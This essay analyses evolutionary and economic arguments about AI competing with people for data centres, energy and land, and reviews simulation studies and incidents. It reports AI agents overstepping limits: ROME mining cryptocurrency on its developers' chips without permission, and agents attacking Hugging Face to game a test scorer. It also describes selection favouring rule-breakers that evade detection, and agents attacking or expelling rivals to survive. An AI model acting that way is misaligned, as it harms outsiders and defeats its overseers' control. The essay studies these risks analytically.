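Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, applies the argument directly to computing hardware. In an interview for BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he imagined two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. He predicted that "the slightly more self-interested one will grab more data centers" because it knows they would make it smarter. Chatbots would then compete, the most competitive would win, and people would be left behind. Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, reports that Hinton made much the same argument in a lecture at Oxford earlier that year.

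In this scenario, the chatbots compete with each other, and people are harmed mainly as a side effect. The winner need not be hostile to people, but its data centres use electricity and land that people could have used.

Hinton's argument assumes that chatbots already have some self-interest and that they could take data centres for themselves. Hinton thinks developers are building in self-interest so that the systems keep working when a data centre fails. As long as companies decide which models run on their chips, a self-interested chatbot would need to earn more for its owner or obtain chips without permission.

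By 2026 Hinton was also applying evolutionary reasoning to the companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* that Hinton compared their race to build the smartest AI to the competition between warring bands that made our ancestors loyal to their own group and cruel to others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the companies aren't creating beings, only programs that predict what beings would say. Marcus may be right about what AI systems experience, but a program that acted like a self-interested being could still take over data centres.

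### Is AI more like a wild animal or a dog?

Dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions. They vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly to people, because breeders chose friendly dogs and often killed those that attacked someone. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use this comparison to argue that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody directs it, but when people do, the result depends on what they want.

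Their argument builds on work by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, small random changes build up over many generations, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody plans anything. AI development differs from this in several ways:

- Engineers introduce many changes deliberately, because they have some idea of what will work.
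- New designs can make large leaps instead of small steps.
- Companies borrow ideas from each other, so an AI system can inherit features from many unrelated systems.
- People decide which systems to train, release and withdraw.

Boudry and Friederich consider the last of these the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated. Developers try to remove deceitful or power-hungry behaviour when they find it, which puts systems with these traits at a disadvantage.

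If companies in the example of the rule-breaking agents discover and withdraw a quarter of the rule-breakers in each generation, the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 each time, so rule-breaking gradually disappears. Any withdrawal rate above one in six makes it decline. The disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore largely about whether developers and customers would catch enough bad behaviour to offset the advantage it gives.

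A selfish system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, which the argument was supposed to explain. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it.

But selection could favour concealment without any system intending to deceive anyone. Suppose that some rule-breakers happen to be harder to spot, so companies catch only a tenth of them. Their numbers grow by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 in each generation, while the easily spotted ones disappear. Developers who judge by the rule-breaking they detect would think the problem was shrinking. This example shows only how AI systems could evolve this way.

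Boudry and Friederich also deny that fierce competition makes products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders didn't understand genetics either, and although their potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous, their crops didn't become selfish as a result.

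The comparison with airlines is most convincing when the customer is the one at risk. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. But a company that uses an AI agent to outbid farmers for land isn't harmed when the farmers lose out. By buying such agents, it encourages developers to make agents that serve their owners regardless of the effect on others. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies want lethal machines. If Boudry and Friederich are right, AI systems are less likely to compete with people for their own ends, but owners can still use them to compete with other people.

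A later essay, *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), notes that domestication has never completely removed an animal's instinct to survive. Sheep and pigs still struggle when people try to slaughter them, because their wild ancestors evolved to stay alive. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so they may be easier to domesticate than any animal. But language models learn from the writing of people, who did evolve to survive, and they may pick up some of the same habits.

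### What would make selection less directed

Boudry and Friederich describe AI systems that copy themselves without supervision as "feral", the word for animals that have completely escaped human control. They agree with Hendrycks that such systems would be very dangerous if they competed for money and computing time over many generations.

AI systems that copied themselves would evolve only if the copies differed in ways that affected how well they spread. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, so they don't evolve. The AI systems would also need chips to run on. A system could rent chips with money it earned online, or use other people's machines without permission.

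Selection could also become less directed while companies still own every system. A developer might keep whichever version earns the most without examining how it does so, or let AI systems choose which new versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich point out that selection by AI systems wouldn't be blind, because capable systems would plan their own development. They also suggest that natural selection will matter less as intelligence increases. But this isn't reassuring if the systems plan for goals that conflict with ours.

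Boudry returned to the subject in a 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which responds to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems spread without human control. They warn that AI systems that can evolve could become dangerous long before they match human intelligence. Bacteria have no intelligence, yet they keep evolving resistance to antibiotics, and smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated.

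Boudry agrees that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to evolution, but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest. One obstacle is that a large AI model needs expensive chips, whose owners may notice unauthorized use, whereas bacteria can live on almost anything.

### Why the two arguments are independent

A system could seek resources without being shaped by selection. Suppose a company builds a single AI system, trains it once, and gives it the goal of proving a very hard theorem. If the system works out that it would succeed sooner with a thousand more chips, it has a reason to acquire them, even though it has no ancestors or rivals. Selection can also lead things that don't reason to seek resources, such as a vine or a computer worm that changes as it spreads.

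An objection to the argument from instrumental convergence may not affect the argument from selection, or vice versa. Gallow's result concerns goals drawn at random, which is not how selection produces them. Boudry and Friederich say that instrumental convergence is outside the scope of their paper. Boudry reports that Friederich came away less worried about evolution but still worried about other ways AI could cause a disaster.

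The remedies are different too. Developers can make a system less likely to reason its way to acquiring resources by giving it small tasks with deadlines and penalizing its use of extra resources, but these limits wouldn't stop a worm from evolving. To guard against selection, people need to control which systems get copied and find the selfish ones before they spread, though a single system could still decide that it needed more chips.

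The two processes can also reinforce each other. Suppose that 100 AI systems each use one unit of resources. Ninety-nine have satiable goals and stay at that level, while one has an insatiable goal and increases its use by 10% a month. After about four years, that system uses as much as the other 99 combined. Although the other 99 have no reason to acquire more, the resources left for people would depend increasingly on the one that does, and on whether anyone stops it.

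## What have AI agents done when resources were scarce?

When a shared resource is scarce, AI agents often use it up, and some attack each other over it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which agents gather apples, catch fish or draw power from a common reserve. Developers have also reported a few cases of agents misusing real computers.

An agent might take too much for several reasons. The resource may serve its goal, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. Its prompt or training reward may push it to gather as much as possible. A language model may also be imitating stories people have written about survival, or it may misjudge how quickly the supply recovers. The reason affects what the agent would do in other settings. An agent that overfishes because of its prompt will stop when someone changes the prompt, but one that needs resources for its goal will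 look for another way to get them.

### Learning to attack over apples

In a simple computer game called Gathering, two agents collect apples for one point each, and every apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam at its rival. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a while but earn no points. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents on many versions of the game for 40 million steps each. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when removed rivals stayed out longer. When training changed how often agents fired, it nearly always made them fire more.

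Suppose an agent has time to pick 20 apples in a round. If 50 grow, both agents can pick 20, so removing the rival gains nothing. If only 20 grow, each gets about ten, so an agent could double its score by removing its rival with a few shots.

The agents in Gathering learned by trial and error and weren't trained on any text, so they can't have been imitating stories. Nobody told them to attack. They did it because it brought them more apples, so Gathering is good evidence that scarcity can produce aggression by itself. But the researchers had given them a goal that no number of apples could satisfy, no penalty for attacking and no way to negotiate.

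### Language models and a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models, which can negotiate, manage a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the stock is permanently lost.

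If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can catch 600 tons in a year. If each takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third month, for a total catch of only 160 tons.

Piatti and colleagues also applied the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, and ran each model 15 times in all. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in eight runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven and GPT-4-turbo with six. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never sustained it for 12 months, and several of them always used it up in the first month.

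Piatti and colleagues think most models overfished because they failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same made the stock last significantly longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%. Greed is a poor explanation, because a purely selfish agent would want the lake to last. It could then catch 120 tons over the year instead of the 20 it gets when everyone empties the lake at once. The instructions also avoided encouraging either greed or cooperation.

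In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined that had been prompted to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from overusing shared resources. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested models in games where agents share a pool and some have more power than others. Many models reasoned accurately about the game and still ran the pool down early. In one comparison GPT-5 made the pool last and o3 didn't, while in another the reverse happened. So misjudgement can't fully explain why models run pools down, at least for newer models.

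### When there is not enough for everyone

GovSim's lake can always support all five agents if they limit what they take. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as a supply goes from plentiful to scarce. Four copies of a model each managed a site that made solar power by day and needed electricity at night. Each site had its own battery, and all four drew on a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from the reserve.

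The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest. Each row covers ten runs of 24 rounds per model.

| Most the reserve can refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
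| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs and drained it when it couldn't. At the slowest rate, the reserve ended up nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt mainly the agents themselves, since they had to take more than 90% of their grid power in the second half of the run. Yet they were short by only about 1.8 kWh a night, less than 5% of the 40 kWh they used, and could have saved that much by switching off some of their equipment.

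The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going, so this is not evidence that the models wanted energy for aims of their own. They also followed the instruction poorly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish agents would do under the same rules. Such agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it if they valued each round at 90%. At those rates, a unit of electricity ten rounds away is worth about 60% or 35% of a unit now, so a modest difference in patience determines whether the reserve lasts.

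The models behaved like the impatient agents, but the experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate. More reasoning time cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but didn't help the other two models. The agents also couldn't talk to each other.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents fish in a harder version of GovSim's lake, where each needed seven units of fish a month to stay alive. In some runs the agents could also cooperate by writing laws as short computer programs and voting on them. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played each version five times.

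When the lake could supply 50 units a month and the agents needed 35, 52.5% of groups without laws and 75% of groups with laws lasted the year without anyone starving. This difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons Rehm made. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units, enough for four agents. At least one agent starved in every group without laws and in 39 of the 40 groups with laws.

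The agents often proposed expelling someone, but they passed only 1.6% of the proposed laws whose preview named the agent who would be removed. When Rehm showed voters the same law in different forms, 8% voted for it if it removed a named agent immediately, and 55% if it postponed the removal until a future crisis.

Seven of the eight models were more willing to vote for a law they had written if it removed another agent than if it removed them. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposals 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed Qwen itself. This looks like an interest in survival, but at best a very fragile one, because agents agreed to their own removal anywhere from 2.5% to 91% of the time depending on a single sentence in the prompt.

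Spare resources helped groups more than persuasion did. When groups had a treasury of 100 units to share, 11 of 40 in the harshest version lasted without starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Agents also almost stopped proposing expulsions.

### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents on a grid where moving uses two units of energy, standing still uses one, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can find energy, share it, use 150 units to create another agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

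When food was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. The researchers studied this with only one model, GPT-4o-mini, because the population grew so fast that the experiment became too expensive to run.

In a test of extreme scarcity, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Killing the other agent could extend an agent's life by at most about 20 steps. The table shows how often each model attacked, with and without a statement in the prompt that the agents were players in a simulation game.

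| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83% of trials. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

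Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, which they probably learned from human writing. They argue that if GPT-4o had only been playing a game, it would have attacked just as often when told it was in one. But the added sentence about a game may have led it to imitate a different kind of story. One attacking agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack", which sounds a lot like a line from a film.

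The prompt didn't include an instruction to survive, but it did say that agents could "attack and kill" others for energy, and the form they filled in at every step had a line for naming a victim. Milder wording gave similar results, but attacking was still one of a handful of listed options. Attacks would be stronger evidence if the agents had to think of violence themselves. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, which fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that larger models are more aggressive.

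In another experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure and warned them in the prompt that the only route crossed poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. GPT-4o went ahead in only a third of trials, though it always did when the route was safe. The researchers see GPT-4o's reluctance as survival taking priority over the task, but an agent that expects to die on the way may also hold back because it decides that it can't complete the task.

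### Using computers without permission

Unlike simulated fish and energy, compute is valuable outside a simulation. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes how the agent diverted some of it. Developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training ROME on programming tasks when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their servers. They traced it to the agent, which had used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tasks didn't require it. The mining took machine time away from training and raised the developers' costs.

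The developers call the mining an instrumental side effect of training by reward. If mining didn't help with the tasks, though, it's unclear what it was instrumental for. An agent in training tries many actions, and this one could have picked up mining from the code and text it had learned from. If mining had earned it higher rewards, it would probably have mined more as training went on, but the developers found no clear pattern over time in the security violations. If the agent had wanted money, it might have tried to spend the coins or rent more chips. The developers don't say how many incidents there were or quote any of the agent's reasoning, so their account can't settle why it mined.

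Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team responded by tightening restrictions. The headline suggests that the agent planned to free itself, which goes well beyond what the developers established.

Agents can also break into computers for reasons that have little to do with scarcity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done it mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, warns that the records were incomplete and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them.

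Learning how a scorer works doesn't leave less of that knowledge for anyone else, so the attack is weak evidence that AI systems would compete with people for energy or land. It is better evidence that agents will harm outsiders to do well on a test. An agent whose score depended on electricity might harm a power company for the same reason.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Two changes to a survival experiment would help to show why an agent takes more than its share. Researchers could remove any instruction to keep itself going, or they could keep the rules and replace hunger and death with neutral terms, such as a counter that must stay above zero. The explanations predict different results:

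| Why the agent takes too much | Without the instruction | In neutral terms |
|---|---|---|
| The resource serves its goal | Continues | Continues |
| It follows the prompt | Stops | Continues |
| It imitates survival stories | Continues | Stops |

Masumori and Ikegami's sentence about a game is a weaker test than neutral terms would be, because the rest of the prompt still refers to dying and killing. Neither change to the prompt would reveal the influence of a training reward, since that influence remains however the prompt is worded. To detect it, developers would need to train versions of the same model with different rewards and compare them.

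Another way to test for imitation is to change what a model has learned. *Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI users affect whether language models trust and cooperate. The researchers train versions of a model under a prosocial or an antisocial condition, then have them fish in GovSim's lake, with 15 runs for each condition. They also place one of these agents among four ordinary ones. If the catches differ under the same rules, the training must be responsible. This would show that training can change how much a model takes, but not that ordinary models learned to take too much in the same way.

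Researchers need a separate test for whether an agent overfishes by mistake. An agent might take 12 tons of fish a month because it wrongly believes the remaining stock triples, and so expects the 40 tons left in the lake to grow back to the full 100. If someone corrects the mistake, the agent should cut its catch to 10 tons, while an agent that knowingly puts this month's catch first would keep taking 12. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses statistics to estimate a model's preferences and errors together. One of its games involves a shared resource that collapses if the players draw it down too far. The model's partner follows a script, so the researchers know that changes in the partner's strategy aren't causing the model's choices.

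In all of these simulations, the agents compete with other software. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with separate groups of language models. Each group managed a shared resource while some of it kept disappearing. Talking helped the language models, but they still coped less well than the people did. This suggests that people are better at managing a shared resource, but it doesn't show how people and language models would divide one between them.

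GovSim can include human players as well as language models, so researchers could have both fish from the same simulated lake. They could then compare how much an AI agent takes when overfishing costs a person real money with how much it takes when overfishing harms only another agent.

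## What happens to people when machines bid for the same land and energy?

In the fishing and energy experiments, agents took what they wanted from a shared supply. But most land and power stations have owners, so a machine, or the company that runs it, would have to outbid other buyers. Higher bids benefit landowners and hurt people who rent their homes and buy their food. Economists disagree about how far wages would fall, but in most of their models, people's living standards eventually depend more on what they own than on whether they can find work.

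### Why a worse producer can still gain from trade

Comparative advantage is the ability to make something while giving up less of other goods than another producer would. Someone can have it while being worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do 20 translations or 4 repairs, and a person can do one translation or one repair. The machine gives up 5 translations for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the person does repairs and sells some of them to the machine's owner for 3 translations each.

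The table shows what each side has after an eight-hour day:

| | Translations | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Person, working alone | 4 | 4 |
| Person, trading | 12 | 4 |
| Machine, working alone | 120 | 8 |
| Machine, trading | 128 | 8 |

Without trade, the person splits the day evenly and the machine spends six hours on translations. With trade, the person does 8 repairs and sells 4 of them, so the machine can spend an extra hour translating.

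The person gains, but may still not earn enough to live on. Nobody will pay more for a person's repair than a machine would charge for the same job. If anyone can rent another machine for $2 an hour, and it does four repairs in that time, a repair costs 50 cents, so a person who does one repair an hour can't earn more than 50 cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but as *Why I’m worried about job loss* points out, we can't infer the level of wages or the number of jobs from comparative advantage.

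The example also leaves out what humans and AI each consume. At the yields given earlier, solar panels on the land that grows one person's wheat could run nearly seven one-kilowatt chips. Suppose the person earns $3,000 a year and would spend all of it on food if necessary, while the chips would earn $5,000 a year after all costs except land. The landowner would then make more by leasing to the owner of the chips. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that if AI can do the same work as a person with fewer physical resources, the resources that keep the person alive would produce more if they went to AI.

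Comparative advantage shows that people do better by trading than by working alone with the same land and tools. But people who lose the land can end up worse off than before the machines arrived.

### Could people keep well-paid jobs?

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people might keep good jobs even if AI became better at all of them. Suppose a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, and a human doctor can produce only $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would give up $1,000. The human doctor therefore keeps the job, and patients who have become richer may pay more for the appointment than they do today.

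This works only while compute is scarce. If someone can build another unit for $100, it would be worth building one for medical appointments too, even though engineering pays better. Competition would bring the price of an AI appointment down to about $100, and a human doctor whose appointments are worth a fifth as much could charge about $20.

Smith responds to people who expect compute to become very cheap by arguing that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and so the value of its best uses. Extra demand raises the price only if supply can't keep up, but Smith gives a reason to expect that it won't. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of compute. The current shortage of memory chips fits this explanation, though it is weak evidence about the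 coming decades.

Smith also makes an exception for energy. A shortage of compute constrains only AI, but people need energy too. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He thinks governments would probably prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI could use, so his optimism about jobs depends partly on what governments do. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added that the real economic danger is AI using up land and energy, and he supported laws limiting how much of both data centres can use.

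### Wages when compute can replace any worker

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who advises the AI company Anthropic on economics, studies wages after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and finds that a worker can then earn no more than the value of the compute that would replace them. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes 50 units of compute, and each unit could earn 40 cents elsewhere, the bookkeeper earns at most $20 an hour.

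Under these conditions wages stop rising with the economy. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. If there are also 100 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 9,900 they receive 1%, even though their pay hasn't changed. People might keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, because the compute is worth more elsewhere. But employers would automate these jobs if they paid more than automation would cost.

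Pay could drop suddenly for some workers. People with a skill can charge extra for it as long as it includes one task that machines can't do, but they lose this premium once machines can do that task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, finds a similar pattern for the whole economy. According to Smith's summary, human work stays valuable while a few tasks still need people, then wages fall abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last one. Korinek makes the same prediction in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

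Restrepo nevertheless expects total wages to end up higher than they would be without AI. He imagines workers moving to a zone without AI and producing what people produced before. In a competitive economy, this move can't increase total output, so the workers must already be producing, and earning, at least as much where they are.

However, the zone would need farms and power stations. If land and energy are scarce, it would have to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that his argument then fails. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI can help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it couldn't, he says, the total of wages and land rents would still rise, and people own the land. But many people own no land, so they may not benefit.

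In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident than he is that workers would gain. They point out that his results hold only if AI can replace scarce materials, space and energy as well as workers. His comparison also starts from a world with no automation, whereas people today want to know whether they would gain from moving from partial to full automation. And the owners of AI might become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what their work is worth.

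### Humans and machines in one economy

Korinek had already built a model that includes land. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines in exactly the same way. Both use resources to maintain themselves, both supply work, and both become more numerous when they get more than their subsistence level, the amount that one human or one machine needs to keep going and replace itself. In the simplest version:

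output = Tᵃ × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)¹⁻ᵃ

Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am are the amounts of work that each human and each machine does. T is the amount of land, or of any other resource in fixed supply. In a competitive market, landowners receive a share, a, of output as rent, which is income from owning something in fixed supply.

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that T, Ah and human subsistence are all 1. Output is then the square root of total work. Without machines, the economy supports one unit of people, which could stand for a billion. Output is 1, and each person gets 0.5 in wages and 0.5 in rent.

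Now add machines that do four units of work for each unit of upkeep, so a unit of machine work costs 0.25. Adding machines is profitable until one more unit of work adds only 0.25 to output, which happens when total work reaches 4 and output reaches 2. Landowners receive half of output, so total rent is 1. The human wage has fallen to 0.25, so each person needs another 0.75 from rent to reach subsistence. If people own all the land, the total rent of 1 supports 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33 units of people.

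If machines own the land, they also receive the rent, and they multiply until upkeep uses the entire output. Total work reaches 16 and output reaches 4. The human wage is then 0.125, an eighth of what a person needs.

| | No machines | People own the land | Machines own the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Human wage | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Rent per person | 0.5 | 0.75 | none |
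| Units of people supported | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |

Output is highest in the economy where people die out, so economic growth doesn't guarantee that people are doing well. Korinek uses this case to argue that an economy doesn't need human customers, since machines can produce entirely for other machines.

Wages fall further in Korinek's model than in Restrepo's because the amount of land is fixed. In Restrepo's model, another unit of compute always adds the same amount to output in the long run. In Korinek's, each new machine has less land to work with and adds less than the one before, which lowers the value of human work too. But the numbers support Restrepo's claim about wages and rent together. If the population stays at 1 instead of growing, people who own the land get 0.25 in wages and 1 in rent. Their wage has halved, but their total income of 1.25 is a quarter higher than before.

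Like the ecologists' equations, the model assumes that people multiply until they have barely enough to live on, which people in rich countries don't do. The result for people who own no land doesn't depend on this assumption, since they get 0.125 whatever the birth rate.

Machines don't need legal rights to act as landowners in this model. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already behave somewhat like his machines, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while their shareholders have little control. If a company spent all its rent on more machines, other people would be left with the same wage of 0.125. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) similarly argue that inequality among a country's people is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains.

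*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) presents a later version of the model and adds an account of how machines could acquire resources. They might be given some at the start, accumulate them by being more productive or more patient than people, or get them outside the market through trickery or force. A 2019 version includes a rough estimate of how much humans and machines each use. In 2018, human consumption made up 68% of US domestic spending, while investment, which Korinek treats as consumption by machines, made up 18%. Investment includes houses and tractors, so most of that 18% had nothing to do with AI.

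### Three ways to avoid the decline

If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek proves that human wages and numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People own all the land, and machines get only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the land, energy and other fixed resources that go into human goods.
- Machines need something that only human work can provide.

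#### People keep the land

In the worked example, people don't have to own everything. The same equations can be solved for the case where people own part of the land and machines own the rest. With machines that do four times as much work as their upkeep costs, people need 56% of the land to support as many of them as lived there before the machines came. The share falls as machines improve, because each piece of land earns more rent:

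| Machine work ÷ upkeep | Wage if people own all the land | Units of people supported if they own all of it | Share of land that supports one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 25 | 2% |

The bottom row is too optimistic because the model has only one good, which stands for both food and electricity, and assumes that more work can always produce more of it from the same land. At today's yields, 2% of the world's farmland would grow enough wheat for about 1.4 billion people. Still, the table suggests that people could live well on a modest share of the land if they kept it.

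People might not keep the land they need. Suppose they start with all of it and each year sell 1% of what they have left to owners who reinvest everything. After 59 years they would own less than the 56% they need in the first row. Every sale could be voluntary, and each seller might be better off for many years. Even if people still legally own the land, the law has to protect it from machines, or owners of machines, that would take it rather than pay.

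#### Machines don't want what people need

Food needs land and sunlight, and solar panels can use both, so this condition doesn't strictly hold even now. But machines won't push up the price of farmland while there are better places to put the panels. Covering the whole Sahara with them, at the yields used earlier, would supply about 92 terawatts, or nearly 1,700 times what data centres used in 2025. If data centres' use doubled every five years, it would reach that level in a little over 50 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 11. Building in deserts could therefore protect farmland for a long time, but this depends almost entirely on how fast machines' energy use grows.

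*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights and take over most work, and landowners in one region after another find that solar panels pay better than crops. People go hungry, though nobody intended to starve them. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends on people losing both their income and their political power before the farms close.

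#### Machines need human work

Today people design chips, build power stations and repair both, so this condition holds. It would fail under full automation, which Restrepo assumes. Even if machines always needed some human work, they might need only a little. If the only essential job were inspecting chip factories, machines would have a reason to keep a few thousand inspectors well fed, and the inspectors might become very rich. Everyone else would depend on what the inspectors chose to buy or give away.

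### When owners can't tell what their machines are doing

In Korinek's model, people who own everything are safe. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own the firms and all the electricity but still end up with nothing to consume.

Each machine in the model turns electricity into output, which its software divides between new machines and goods for people. New machines inherit the software. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine gets less as the number of machines rises.

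Suppose, using invented numbers, that each machine lasts one year and takes one unit of output to replace, and that total output is 9 × machines ÷ (machines + 1). People get the most when there are 2 machines, which produce 6 units. Replacing the machines takes 2 of these, and the other 4 go to people. Now suppose that software that builds more machines gradually takes over. The number of machines grows to 8, when all 8 units of output go into replacing them and people get none.

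Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers can judge a machine only by its performance, which also varies for other reasons, the economy has only one stable outcome, in which people get nothing. This is true of even very good monitoring, as long as it is imperfect. If buyers could read a machine's software perfectly, this wouldn't happen, because they would pay less for machines that made too many machines, so firms would use fewer of them and they would die out.

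The proof relies on very small changes. Suppose diverting an extra fraction d of its output to making machines gives a machine a growth advantage of d, while lower prices reduce its growth by 10 × d². If it diverts 50%, the penalty of 2.5 outweighs the advantage of 0.5. If it diverts 1%, the advantage of 0.01 is ten times the penalty of 0.001. Better monitoring might raise the 10 to 1,000, but for a machine that diverted 0.01%, the advantage would still exceed the penalty. Once such machines are normal, others can divert slightly more, and the process repeats.

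This result is a warning about relying on prices alone. In the model, nobody bans a type of machine or investigates why there is less food each year, but companies and governments can do both. The gradual change would also take many generations of machines, which would give people time to respond. But the result shows that legal ownership is not enough if owners can't tell what their machines do with the electricity, and people would need to act well before the shortage became severe.

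### Do rents rise when AI gets cheaper?

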